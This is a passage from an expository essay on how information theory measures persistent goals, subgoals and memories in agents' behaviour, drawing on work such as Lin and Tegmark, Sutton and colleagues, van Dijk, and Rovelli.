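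The same holds when memories fail gradually. If the middle corridor were 1,000 steps long, a guard who relied on one of the unreliable memories from the previous section would reach the second junction with almost no information left about the original instructions, while a guard with three copies, repaired after every step, would still have nearly all of it. Someone watching the guard in the corridor couldn't tell which kind of memory the guard had.

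When researchers test the persistence claim by plotting the goal information in each action against time, the curve may fall simply because the later part of the route has fewer junctions. A fairer test compares early and late decision points where different goals would call for different actions. Averaging over stretches of behaviour can also work if each stretch includes enough of these points and the early and late stretches offer similar choices.

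Goyal and colleagues call such places decision states. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, an agent that starts at the foot of the T has only one decision state, the junction. Goyal and colleagues penalised agents for actions that depended on the goal. After training in mazes of two rooms, these agents solved mazes of ten small rooms almost perfectly, while agents trained without the penalty solved fewer than half. Goyal and colleagues interpret the penalty as encouraging useful habits that the agent drops only when the goal requires it. Their result is evidence against treating a weak dependence on the goal as a sign of weak goal pursuit.

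Research on robots that work with people relies on the same distinction. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, study situations such as cooking, where people making pancakes and people making muffins both start by mixing batter. For each state, they add up the differences between the actions that each pair of possible goals would call for. When the total is high, the robot can learn a lot about the goal from the person's next action. The total is zero when every goal calls for the same action, and the robot's beliefs about the goal then don't change. Ghose and colleagues assume that the person's goal remains constant, so their work illustrates how a lasting goal can show in behaviour only some of the time, but it doesn't test whether human goals last.

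Brain recordings can sometimes show an animal's goal when its movements do not. Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, found neurons in rats that represent the animal's next destination throughout a journey. The signal appears before the rat sets off and doesn't require it to sense the distant goal. When the rat is about to go to the wrong place, the neurons indicate that wrong destination at the beginning of the trial, possibly before the rat has made any movement that would let an observer tell where it is going.

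## Why does a fixed goal carry no measurable information unless goals vary?

The guard's turn at each junction carried 1 bit about the instructions because the guard was equally likely to have either set. If the building's owner had only ever wanted the north doors checked, the guard would still remember the instructions all the way through the building, take the north arm around both courtyards, and behave quite differently under other instructions. But neither turn would carry any information about the instructions, because the guard could only have had one set.

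### The zero-entropy argument

If the goal G has only one possible value, that value has probability 1, so H(G) = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. Mutual information is never negative and never exceeds H(G), so I(G;X) = 0 for any X, even the whole trajectory. Conditioning on the state Z also gives zero, because I(G;X|Z) cannot exceed H(G|Z), which is zero. This is true however strongly the goal shapes behaviour.

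Claude Shannon designed information theory to measure selection among possible messages, so a goal that never varies carries no measurable information. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, quote his remark that an actual message is "one selected from a set of possible messages", and point out that a source with only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complicated the messages are. Similarly, if a builder will build either a cathedral or a palace, the goal carries at most 1 bit, however detailed the plans are.

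The probabilities matter as much as the number of goals. Suppose the guard now makes mistakes, and takes the instructed arm with probability 0.9 at each junction, independently of the other turns. The guard follows the same rule in every row of this table, and only the owner's habits differ:

| How often the owner says "north" | Entropy of the goal, in bits | Bits about the goal in one turn |
|---|---|---|
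| Always | 0 | 0 |
| 99% of the time | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 90% of the time | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| 50% of the time | 1 | 0.53 |

With eight equally likely goals, the ceiling rises to 3 bits. The 9.4 bits in van Dijk's grid likewise depend on his decision to make all goals equally likely. If the agent spent 99% of its time heading for one cell and divided the rest evenly among the others, the goal's entropy would be about 0.17 bits. The average of 1.06 bits per step would then have to fall below that, even if the agent chose its moves by the same rule.

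### Pooling agents whose goals differ

In a large group of walkers, half walk to one village all their lives and half to another. Each walker also changes sides of the path with probability 0.1 per step, as before, regardless of destination. No walker ever changes destination, so the joint chain of destination and side is reducible, and the theorem that information decays to zero no longer applies.

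Lin and Tegmark work out what happens instead. Let X and Y be the states at two moments, and let Z record which closed part of the chain the state belongs to. Then

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|Z) + H(Z)

For the walkers, Z is the goal. Both states fully reveal the goal, so they share H(Z) bits of information about it. The other term is the mutual information between the states among walkers with the same goal. That term decays exponentially with lag, while H(Z) stays constant, so the total mutual information levels off at H(Z). Across the pooled walkers, it is 1.53 bits at a lag of one step, 1.12 at four steps and 1.008 at ten, and it never falls below 1.

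For a single walker, Z never varies, so H(Z) is zero and the plateau disappears. Only the information about the side of the path remains, and it is almost gone after ten steps.

An observer who sees only behaviour may find that the shared information levels off below the entropy of the goals. Suppose half of a group of guards have permanent instructions to turn north, the other half have permanent instructions to turn south, and each turn has a 10% chance of being a mistake. Any two turns by the same guard go the same way with probability 0.82, so they share 0.32 bits, whether they are consecutive or a thousand nights apart. Three turns share 0.75 bits with three later ones, and ten share 0.995 bits with ten later ones. With more turns, the shared information approaches 1 bit, the entropy of the instructions.

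The record of just one guard would show a series of independent turns, nine in ten of them to the same side. Once that frequency is known, no turn helps to predict any other. The mutual information between turns is therefore zero at every lag, even though the guard has followed the same instructions for years.

### Non-ergodic mixtures

A process is ergodic if one long enough record has the same statistics as the whole ensemble. Each guard's turns form an ergodic process, but the pooled turns do not, because no single record includes both kinds of guard. *The permutation entropy rate equals the metric entropy rate* uses a theorem that any non-ergodic source is a mixture of ergodic ones.

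*Signatures of Infinity* (Crutchfield and Marzen, 2015) analyses such mixtures with coins. Someone picks a coin with a randomly chosen bias and tosses it indefinitely. Each coin's tosses are independent, but past tosses help a person who doesn't know the bias to predict future ones. The paper divides the information that past and future share into a part that remains once the bias is known and a part due to the bias alone. The first part is zero for both the coins and the guards.

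Researchers often treat frequencies in one long record as probabilities. Kolmogorov (1968) notes in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* that this is rigorous only if the process mixes fast enough. The process formed by pooling the guards never mixes, so the frequencies in one guard's record cannot be used as probabilities for the whole group.

Ball, Diakonova and MacKay (2010), in *Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information*, reach the same conclusion for physical systems that settle permanently into one of several regimes, as a magnet does when it cools and becomes magnetised in one direction. The information that persists forever is the entropy of the regimes' probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and measuring it takes many independent runs. These probabilities may depend on how the runs start or on chance events early in each run. Agents that start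 out identical could therefore also produce a plateau, if early chance events gave them different lasting goals.

A single record shows no plateau, with one exception, which is behaviour that repeats in a cycle. A guard whose only instruction is to alternate between north and south each night has a fixed goal, yet any one night's direction determines all the others. If the recording starts on a random night, the directions share 1 bit at every lag. Ball and colleagues found the same effect in the logistic map, a simple equation that can produce repeating cycles. Across a gap of 100,000 steps, the shared information rose by 1 bit each time the length of the cycle doubled. *The Elusive Present* (2015) concludes from a study of the same map that the plateau measures a failure to mix and can't serve as a general test for organisation.

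A plateau is therefore weak evidence of a goal, because it may come from a timetable in one agent's record, or from a trait such as the walkers' height in pooled records.

### When there is nothing to learn

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby study predictive information, the information that a process's past provides about its future. They simulated rows of a billion tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, with a coupling strength that set how strongly neighbours tended to point the same way. They kept the coupling constant throughout one row and reset it to a random value every 400,000 magnets in another.

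With a fixed coupling, the predictive information stayed constant as the observed stretch grew longer, because only the nearest magnet helped to predict the next. When the coupling changed, predictive information grew with the logarithm of the stretch's length, because a longer stretch gave a better estimate of the current coupling. The fixed coupling influenced every magnet just as the changing one did, but an observer had nothing to learn about it. Similarly, a goal that never varies can influence an agent's behavior without giving an observer anything to learn about the goal.

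Bialek and colleagues show that when a process has K adjustable numerical parameters, drawn at random once at the start, the predictive information from N observations grows as (K/2) log₂ N. Crutchfield and Marzen attribute this growth to the mechanism that selects the parameters in each trial and then stores them.

The plateau therefore depends on the kind of goal. If agents choose from a finite list, the predictive information due to the goal cannot exceed the list's entropy. If each agent has its own preferred temperature, which could be any number in a range, this information grows by about half a bit each time the record doubles in length and never levels off. *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks* (2011) gives the related result that a stationary process has infinite information between past and future if the distribution over its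 ergodic components has infinite entropy.

Unknown parameters and long-range correlations within a process can contribute to predictive information in the same way, as Bialek and colleagues point out, so the measure cannot identify the source of the predictability. A group of agents with different fixed goals can have the same predictive information as a group of identical agents whose behaviour drifts very slowly. Researchers who record fruit flies have therefore had to separate individual differences from slow correlations.

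### Ways to supply the variation

Researchers who want a figure above zero have to get variation from somewhere, and each source of it answers a different question.

Pooling many agents shows how far lasting differences between them make their behaviour predictable, but the result depends on who is in the population. If a company assigns 99% of its guards to the north side, their instructions can account for at most 0.08 bits of shared information, compared with up to 1 bit if the company divides them evenly. Other differences can also be mistaken for goals. If left-handed guards prefer to turn left and the company happens to post most of them to the north side, the guards' turns will reflect handedness as well as instructions.

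**One agent that changes goals.** An investigator can measure how long one agent keeps each goal if the record includes many changes. The information then declines slowly, like that of the two-village variable with p = 0.001, and never reaches a true plateau. The result depends on how the agent divides its time between goals and on how long the investigator watches. The two-village variable changes once every 1,000 steps on average, so a record of 500 steps has about a 60% chance of containing no change and looking like the record of an agent with a permanent goal.

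An experimenter can toss a coin each night to decide which instructions the guard receives. The instructions are then unrelated to the guard's handedness or past habits, so any information about them in the guard's turns must come from their effect on the guard. If the experimenter sets the goal once and examines only much later decisions, they can also measure how long that effect lasts.

The experimenter's choice of probabilities determines which row of the earlier table applies. One way to avoid this arbitrariness is to report the largest value any probabilities would give, which engineers call the channel capacity. For the guard who makes mistakes, it is 0.53 bits per turn. The capacity still depends on which goals the experimenter lists.

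Even when an agent has only one goal, an observer may not know what it is. Suppose a walker has only ever had one destination. An observer whose prior makes eight villages equally likely can gain 3 bits by watching the walk, and methods for inferring goals from behaviour usually start from this kind of uncertainty. The walker's sister, who already knows the village, learns nothing about the destination from the same walk. The measured information is how much a particular observer can expect to learn, so it can differ between observers of the same behaviour.

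### Information without an ensemble

Kolmogorov wanted a measure of information that needs no ensemble. He asked whether it was reasonable to treat *War and Peace* as one of a set of "possible novels", each with a probability. An agent that has lived one life with one goal raises a similar problem, since nobody can say which other goals belong in the set.

His alternative is algorithmic information, which he defines with computer programs. The complexity K(y) of a record y is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when it has x as an input. The information that x provides about y is

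K(y) − K(y|x)

Suppose a craftsman lays the same intricate mosaic in a different courtyard every year and has never wanted to make any other. The pattern is certain, so its Shannon entropy is zero. But a program that reproduces the record of this year's work can be much shorter if it can copy the pattern from last year's record. If the shortest description of the pattern takes 50,000 bits, the two records share roughly that much algorithmic information, or more if they have other details in common.

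This makes algorithmic information attractive for studying a single agent, but it measures the complexity of the shared structure and is a poor measure of how strongly a goal controls behaviour. For example, the guard who always goes north follows a rule that takes only a few bits to state. The measure also counts everything else the records have in common, such as the shape of the tiles and the craftsman's way of walking.

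It has two technical problems as well. Its value depends on the programming language, and Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits. A gap that size hardly matters for a 50,000-bit mosaic, but it is much larger than the difference between north and south. He also notes that no general procedure can calculate these complexities. Compression software can find a description of a record, but it can't rule out a shorter one. The difference between two lengths found this way can therefore be too high or too low.

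Shannon's theory and algorithmic information theory largely agree once there is an ensemble. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), Shannon's mutual information is essentially the average of algorithmic mutual information. Algorithmic information is therefore most useful when there is only a single long record and the goal is complex.

### Does the information belong to the agent?

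One objection is that goal information is a property of the ensemble and that we can learn nothing about the agent from it. The table of guards seems to support this, because the same guard, following the same rule, has turns that carry anywhere from 0 to 0.53 bits, depending entirely on the owner.

The objection is right about the number. Bialek and colleagues accept a similar conclusion for complexity, which they choose to define as an average over an ensemble of signals. But the number is calculated from two sets of probabilities. The first is p(g), the probability of each goal, which may come from an employer, an experimenter or an observer. The second, the probability of each behaviour when the agent has a given goal, is a fact about the agent in its surroundings and is the same in every row of the table.

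Interventions can reveal this second ingredient even when the agent's own record cannot. If a cart on a rail takes the north arm every night, like the guard who always goes north, neither record contains any goal information. But if the owner then asks for the south doors, the guard goes south and the cart still goes north. They already differed in how they would respond to that request, but their records couldn't show it because the owner had never made the request before.

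This reply works only if someone can change the goal and leave the rest of the agent alone, as with a guard who takes instructions. It is much less clear that it works for a system whose only goal is built in, such as a thermostat fixed at 20 degrees. An engineer could build a second thermostat for 25 degrees and compare the two, but the result would describe a family of designs rather than the original thermostat.

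Van Dijk avoids this difficulty by building variation into the concept of goal-directed behaviour, which he takes to imply an ability to distinguish between goals, so that the agent can select one and act on it. That suits his model, in which the agent has many goals, but as a general definition it would exclude an animal that flexibly pursued one inborn aim all its life. The same choice arises for the definitional claim. If the test for agency is dependence measured in an agent's own record, the most single-minded agents may fail it, but including what would happen under other goals requires specifying those goals and how the agent could come to have them.

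## How long does information about subgoals last, compared with the overall goal?

An agent can pursue a fixed goal in parts, so its behaviour can change while the goal stays the same. Someone walking to a distant village heads first for a bridge, then for an inn, then for a gap in a wall. Each of these is a subgoal, an aim that the walker holds for part of the journey. A subgoal guides hundreds of footsteps, so information about it should outlast information about a single footstep but not information about the village.

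### Goals, options and actions

The standard mathematical description of such layers comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual model of an agent that picks one action at each step.) Their basic unit is the option, a course of action that can last for many steps. It has three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent can start the option
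- a policy, which selects actions while the option runs
- a termination condition, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

An agent can start a door-opening option wherever there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step.

A higher-level policy chooses an option, the agent follows it until it ends, and the policy chooses again. Options can also select other options, which allows any number of layers. With three layers, the agent chooses subgoals to reach the overall goal and actions to reach each subgoal. Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a grid of four rooms, with two options per room, one for reaching each hallway. The same eight options helped the agent plan routes to two different goals, although it also needed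 single steps to reach the one in the middle of a room.

An agent's position is then not enough to predict its next action. Sutton and colleagues point out that picking up an object and putting it down may require different actions in the same intermediate state, so the agent has to remember which option it is following. But if each option's policy depends only on the state, someone who knows the state S and the current option O learns nothing more about the next action A from the goal. The goal affects the action only through the option, which means that

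I(G;A|S) ≤ I(G;O|S)

An action can therefore never reveal more about the goal than the subgoal behind it would.

The framework doesn't specify how long each layer lasts. In *Generating Long-term Trajectories Using Deep Hierarchical Networks*, Zheng, Yue and Lucey (2017) model basketball players and assume that subgoals last much longer than individual movements. Movements take milliseconds, while subgoals such as getting behind two defenders last for seconds, and a player may drop a subgoal before reaching it. They trained neural networks on tracking data from professional games, initially treating the next place where a player stopped as the player's subgoal. Professional analysts judged the resulting trajectories more realistic than those from models without layers. This suggests that the assumption is useful, but Zheng and colleagues did not measure the difference in duration.

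### Three timescales in one curve

Suppose a walker spends years travelling between places, with three binary variables: which of two villages to walk to, which of two landmarks to head for next, and which side of the path to keep to. At each step the walker redraws the village with probability 1/1,000, the landmark with probability 1/50 and the side with probability 1/3. Each redraw is a fair coin toss, so it leaves the value unchanged half the time.

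If the average time between redraws is T steps, each of these is a two-state variable that flips with probability 1/(2T) per step, so its λ₂ is 1 − 1/T. Calculated as before, the bits remaining at each lag are:

| Lag in steps | Side of path, T = 3 | Landmark, T = 50 | Village, T = 1,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.51 |
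| 50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

After 10 steps, the information about the side of the path is gone, but just over half the information about the landmark remains. After 200 steps, only the information about the village is still substantial. It is 0.56 bits, the same as for the landmark after 10 steps, because each lag is a fifth of the respective variable's average time between redraws.

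On a plot where each doubling of the lag takes up the same width, the sum falls in three stages, separated by two shoulders where the decline slows. The sum drops by 0.19 bits between 4 and 8 steps, at the first shoulder, and by 0.26 between 16 and 32. It then drops by 0.18 between 64 and 128 steps, at the second shoulder, and by 0.21 between 256 and 512. The shoulders are slight because each variable starts to fade before the faster one has finished, and measurements on a real agent could easily miss them. If the average times were 3, 3,000 and 3 million steps, the curve would level off near 2 bits and again near 1 bit.

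Adding the columns also assumes that the three variables are independent, but goals normally influence subgoals. Suppose that each new landmark matches the current village 90% of the time, because the bridge is usually on the way to one village and the inn on the way to the other. The landmark then retains 0.21 bits at a lag of 200 steps, about a thousand times as much as before. The walker has nearly always redrawn the landmark by then, but while the village stays the same, it keeps favoring the same landmark. An investigator who measured only landmarks might conclude that subgoals last much longer than they do. To avoid this, they could compare landmarks within journeys to the same village.

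### How many levels can produce a power law

The three-level curve eventually decays exponentially, as it must for a finite Markov chain that loses information about its past. Adding levels postpones the exponential decay. If each level lasts 20 times as long as the one below it, six levels cover durations from 3 steps to almost 10 million. With no limit on the number of levels, the decay may never become exponential. Lin and Tegmark prove that it can follow a power law, in which information falls in proportion to τ^(−k), where τ is the lag and k is a constant. Information then falls by the same fraction each time the lag doubles, rather than with each additional step as in exponential decay.

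The proof uses a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of random rules for replacing symbols in which each replacement depends only on the symbol it replaces. In the simplest version, the process starts with one random symbol a and replaces it with q new ones, drawing each independently from P(b|a), the probability that a new symbol is b given that the old one was a. It then replaces each new symbol in the same way, so there are q^u symbols after u rounds. If we read this as a plan, the first symbol is the overall goal, the symbols from later rounds are shorter and shorter subgoals, and those from the last round are the sequence of actions.

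Two actions that are τ places apart typically have their nearest common ancestor about log_q τ generations up. The path from one action up to this ancestor and down to the other therefore has about Δ = 2 log_q τ links. Each link works like one step of a Markov chain, so information decays exponentially along the path, in proportion to |λ₂|^(2Δ), where λ₂ is the second largest eigenvalue of the matrix of probabilities P(b|a). Substituting for Δ gives

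|λ₂|^(4 log_q τ) = τ^(−k), with k = 4 log_q(1/|λ₂|)

The information decays exponentially with the length of the path, but that length grows only logarithmically with the lag, so the information decays as a power law of the lag.

Lin and Tegmark checked the result in a simulation with two symbols and q = 2, in which each new symbol matched its parent with probability 0.9. This makes λ₂ equal to 0.8 and k about 1.29, so 41% of the information remains each time the lag doubles. Two actions whose nearest common ancestor is ten generations up are typically several hundred places apart and share about 0.0001 bits. An ordinary chain with the same λ₂ would retain only about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ bits after 1,000 steps.

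The theorem states that there are probabilistic context-free grammars whose mutual information decays as a power law. It doesn't state that all of them behave this way, and some decay exponentially. The proof relies on several conditions:

- The matrix of replacement probabilities is irreducible and aperiodic, as in the theorem for Markov chains.
- The tree is balanced, so the distance between actions grows exponentially with the number of links between them.
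- Each replacement depends only on the symbol being replaced. The symbols that replace it may depend on one another, which changes the constant in front of the power law but not k.
- The lag is long, and the tree is deep enough to contain such lags.

Having many levels isn't enough to produce a power law either. In the three-level example, the observer sees each variable directly, and each contributes up to a full bit. Adding more such levels would make the sum fall by about one bit for every 20-fold increase in lag, which is a logarithmic decline. In the grammar, the observer sees only the actions, and higher-level choices affect those actions through a longer chain of unreliable links. Each slower level therefore contributes a fixed fraction of what the level below it contributes, which produces the power law.

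An agent can generate such a tree without planning everything in advance. Lin and Tegmark describe a simplified neural network in which each layer keeps its state for a fixed time, then takes a new one that depends on the layer above. If these times grow by a constant factor from layer to layer, the network reproduces the grammar's tree. A network with finitely many layers can therefore approximate a power law up to roughly how long its slowest layer keeps a state.

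### Why a power law does not prove hierarchy

Researchers have taken power-law decay in birdsong and in sequences of chimpanzee actions as evidence of an underlying hierarchy, but such decay also occurs in systems without goals or subgoals. One example is a standard model of a magnet at its critical temperature, where it is about to lose its magnetisation. Lin and Tegmark also found roughly power-law decay in the human genome, English text and a Bach partita.

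The inference is doubtful even for language, where hierarchy is well established. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, tested Lin and Tegmark's assumptions on the grammatical trees of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Information between words did fall roughly as a power law with their distance in the sentence, but the explanation failed at three points:

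- Information also fell as a power law with the number of links in the tree, where the argument requires exponential decay.
- The trees were lopsided. The distance between words grew more slowly than the number of links, in proportion to its 0.72 power, instead of growing exponentially.
- The material below one noun phrase carried information about the material below another, even when the types of both phrases were already known. A context-free grammar rules this out.

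They found the same pattern in English Wikipedia and in a Japanese collection.

Short sequences are another problem. Nakaishi and colleagues fitted a context-free grammar to the newspaper sentences and generated about 13 million trees from it. The theorem guarantees exponential decay along the links of such trees at long distances, but these trees were too small to show it. Birdsong and chimpanzee action sequences are often about as short as these sentences, so the theorem is of little use for them. It might still apply to whole books, where chapters contain sections and sections contain paragraphs, but the researchers found no collection of analysed texts large enough to test this.

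A plan can also be hierarchical without information decaying as a power law. Suppose a plan consists of one small task followed by the rest of the plan, which is divided the same way. This plan has as many levels as tasks, but the number of links between two tasks grows in proportion to the distance between them. If information decays exponentially along the links, it also decays exponentially with distance in the sequence. Many everyday plans probably look more like this than like a balanced tree.

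### Two kinds of subgoal

Sutton and colleagues show how an agent can learn to reach a subgoal, but assume that someone has already specified it. Many algorithms for finding subgoals look for bottlenecks in the environment, such as doorways. *What do You Want to do Today?* instead proposes that an agent achieves a subgoal when a new part of its goal begins to guide its actions. For example, a foraging bee first needs to know only which patch of its habitat to fly to, and considers individual flowers after it arrives.

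In his thesis, van Dijk turns this idea into two measurements. Let Eₜ₋₁ be all the agent's states and actions up to the previous step, and sₜ its present state.

- New goal information is I(G;Aₜ|Eₜ₋₁,sₜ), the amount that the present action adds to what the earlier trajectory already shows about the goal.
- Old goal information is I(G;Eₜ₋₁|Aₜ,sₜ), the amount that the earlier trajectory shows about the goal beyond what the present action shows.

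Van Dijk interprets new goal information as what the agent has to load into its working memory, and old goal information as what it can now remove. He calculated both for an agent in a grid of six rooms, weighting each cell by how often the agent was there.

Both quantities peak around doorways. An agent on its way to another room needs to know which door to use. Once it reaches the doorway, it no longer needs that information, but needs to know where in the next room its goal is. Only new goal information peaks where routes between different doorways cross, because the agent has to find out which doorway to head for but still needs what it already knew. Van Dijk therefore distinguishes subgoals where the agent replaces one part of the goal in working memory with another, as at doorways, from those where it only adds a part, as at crossing points. A method that looks only for bottlenecks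 would find the doorways but could miss the crossing points.

A weakness of the measure of old goal information is that it includes information the present action doesn't use but a later action will. For example, when the guard in the building with two courtyards is in the middle corridor, the first turn reveals the instructions but the present step forward doesn't, so the old goal information is 1 bit. The guard will need that bit again at the second junction. An agent that removed all old goal information from memory would have to load some of it again later.

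Another experiment in the thesis shows how a goal can divide into layers. Van Dijk compressed the agent's goal into a summary with a limited number of values, keeping as much as possible of the information that affects its actions. In a grid of six rooms, a summary with six values closely matched the rooms. Six values also used the summary's capacity most efficiently, and the most efficient numbers for grids with four and nine rooms were four and nine. In an irregular grid of six rooms, however, the most efficient number was seven, because the summary divided the largest room in two. The layers therefore depend on how the possible goals are distributed as well as on the walls.

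### When layers are misleading

While an agent pursues a subgoal that serves many goals, an observer can't tell which of those goals it has. Suppose a walker has eight equally likely destinations, six of them across a bridge. When the walker sets out for the bridge, an observer's uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2.6, and the rest of the way to the bridge reveals nothing more. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that this helps the agent, because if its goal changes on the way, its steps so far are more likely to suit the new goal too. It also means that the walker can switch between two destinations across the bridge without any visible sign until after the crossing. Estimates of how long goals last therefore cannot be more precise than the length of the subgoals they share. This limit also matters when an observer tries to infer goals that can change.

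An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal after the goal that led to it has changed. In the basic options framework, the agent follows an option until it ends. If an option ends with probability 1/50 at each step, it lasts another 50 steps on average after the goal changes, however long it has already run. During those steps, the agent's actions carry information about its old goal but not its new one.

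Sutton and colleagues suggest that at each step, the agent compare the expected reward from continuing the option with that from choosing again, and switch if choosing again is better. They prove that this never makes the agent worse off on average. In a navigation task with seven landmarks, an agent that had to reach each landmark before choosing again took 600 steps, while one that could switch early took 474. The shortest possible route took 425. An agent that made this comparison using the rewards for its new goal could abandon an outdated subgoal immediately.

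Some subgoals last because every goal requires them. Sutton and colleagues use the example of a robot docking with its battery charger. If each robot in a group has its own charger, information about which charger a robot uses could last through dozens of job changes. A ranking of variables by lifetime would then place the charger above the job, even though the robot recharges only so that it can work. Lifetime alone therefore cannot show whether a variable is a goal or a subgoal.

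Habits can also look like a hierarchy. A person leaving home may always lock the door, try the handle and put the key in the same pocket. This sequence may be part of a fixed morning routine, which is part of a weekly timetable. The person's behaviour would then contain information on several timescales, even if no goal still guided it.

In the options framework, options can respond to the state at every step, and a fixed sequence of actions is a special case called a macro-operator. If someone jams the lock, a person following a fixed sequence will turn the key, try the handle and walk away, while a person trying to secure the house will notice that the door is still open and do something else. Jamming the lock can therefore reveal that someone is following a fixed sequence, but a more flexible habit might include a response to jammed locks and so go undetected.

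## How can a stored memory be told apart from a goal?

Stored memories, like habits, can be mistaken for goals because they persist, and some outlast any goal the agent pursues. An investigator who finds a persistent state inside an agent therefore has to work out whether it records a past event, steers the agent towards a future outcome, or does both.

### Two identical lists

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the best-known example, which comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down everything that goes in. If nobody makes a mistake, the two lists contain the same words. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, while the shopper corrects what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

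Persistent states inside an agent can differ in the same way:

- A memory carries information about past events that acted on it.
- A goal carries information about future events that it helps to bring about.

These two descriptions give a time-direction test. A state passes the backward half if earlier events shaped it and the forward half if it shapes later events, and it can pass both.

### Why mutual information cannot decide

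Mutual information is symmetric, so a shopping list and a basket share the same number of bits whether someone filled the basket from the list or wrote the list by looking in the basket.

Knowing which came first helps, because the detective's note can't have influenced a purchase that had already happened. But a state can come before an event and carry information about it without helping to cause it. For example, a neighbour might overhear at breakfast what the shopper's household needs and write down a prediction of what the shopper will buy.

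To put numbers on this, suppose the household asks for either tea or coffee each day, with equal probability. The shopper writes the request on a list, then buys what is on the list, and the detective notes the purchase. Each of these three steps has a 10% chance of an error that swaps the two drinks. The neighbour's prediction also has a 10% chance of being wrong about the request. All the errors are independent. The table gives the bits that each piece of writing shares with the request and with the purchase:

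| What someone wrote | Bits about the request | Bits about the purchase | Bits about the purchase, given the request | Bits about the purchase if a coin toss sets the writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's list | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Detective's note | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Neighbour's prediction | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The shopper's list and the detective's note share exactly as much information with the purchase, so mutual information can't tell them apart.

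Conditional mutual information is a little better at telling a memory from a goal. It is written I(F;M|P), where P is what happened earlier, M is the state and F is a later event. It is zero for the neighbour's prediction, because all the prediction's information about the purchase comes from the request. It is 0.21 bits for the shopper's list, because when the shopper writes down the wrong drink, that drink usually ends up in the basket.

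This measure can fail in two ways. If the shopper never made a mistake in writing the list, the list would always match the request and add no information beyond it, even though it still guided the purchase. And if the investigator doesn't know about the request, they can't condition on it, so the neighbour's prediction still seems to provide 0.20 bits.

An intervention avoids both problems. Suppose someone rewrites the shopper's list before each trip, choosing the drink by tossing a coin. The purchase still matches the list nine times out of ten, so the list still carries 0.53 bits of information about the purchase. If they rewrite the detective's note or the neighbour's prediction in the same way instead, the purchase doesn't change, and the note or prediction no longer carries any information about it.

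Ebtekar and Hutter (2024) explain why in *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's intervention operator, do(M = m), which fixes a variable at a chosen value and disconnects it from its usual causes, but leaves its influence on other variables intact. After the prankster's coin toss, the shopper's list no longer carries information about the breakfast request. Setting a state from outside therefore erases what it recorded, but the state can still guide behavior.

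For the same reason, an experimenter can't confirm that a state is a memory by setting it. They have to vary the past event instead. For example, if they put a different drink in the basket before the detective looks, the detective's note changes too.

### Why interventions change only the future

The test has a direction in time because interventions affect only later events. The elementary laws of mechanics don't explain this asymmetry, because they work equally well in both directions of time. Rovelli (2022) looks for an explanation in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics*, using the example of a stone that falls into a quiet pond and sends out circular waves.

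Suppose the stone had not fallen into the pond. We can keep the pond's past fixed and calculate a different future, in which the water stays calm, or keep its future fixed and calculate a different past. That different past is consistent with mechanics, but it requires undisturbed water to have moved in just the way needed to produce circular waves spreading from a single point. This seems absurd because undisturbed water settles down.

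Rovelli's explanation is that entropy was lower in the past. Thermodynamic entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe on a large scale. The stone arrives with far more energy than a typical water molecule, and after the impact this energy gradually spreads through the pond, raising the entropy. If the stone had only as much energy as a molecule's random thermal motion, its fall would have no detectable effect. If two stones bounce off each other without friction, nothing in the collision itself makes the earlier velocities the cause and the later ones the effect.

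### What a trace requires

The waves are also a trace, since someone who sees them can tell that something hit the water and where. In *Memory and Entropy*, Rovelli (2022) asks why the world contains so many traces of the past and none of the future. In his model, heavy balls fly around a closed room where pendulums hang almost still. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum, which swings until friction stops it. A widely swinging pendulum is evidence of a past collision but gives no information about future ones.

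Rovelli shows that three conditions are enough to produce traces like this:

- **Separate systems.** The balls and the pendulums interact so rarely that they would take longer to reach a common temperature than the whole period of interest.
- **A temperature difference.** The balls have more energy on average than the pendulums. If both had the same average energy, pendulums would speed up balls as often as balls set pendulums swinging, and a swinging pendulum would not be evidence of a collision.
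- **Slow thermalisation.** A pendulum that has been hit must take longer to settle down than the memory needs to last.

A crater on the Moon meets the same conditions as the waves on the pond, but it lasts much longer because erosion on the Moon is slow.

Rovelli also derives a limit on how much information such a memory can hold. While a trace lasts, the warmer environment passes some energy ΔE to the memory, which raises the total entropy by ΔE/Tₘ − ΔE/Tₑ. Rovelli argues that the information has to come from this increase and so can't exceed it, which gives

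I < [C(Tₑ − Tₘ)² / (kTₑTₘ)] × (1 − e^(−τₘ/τₑₘ))

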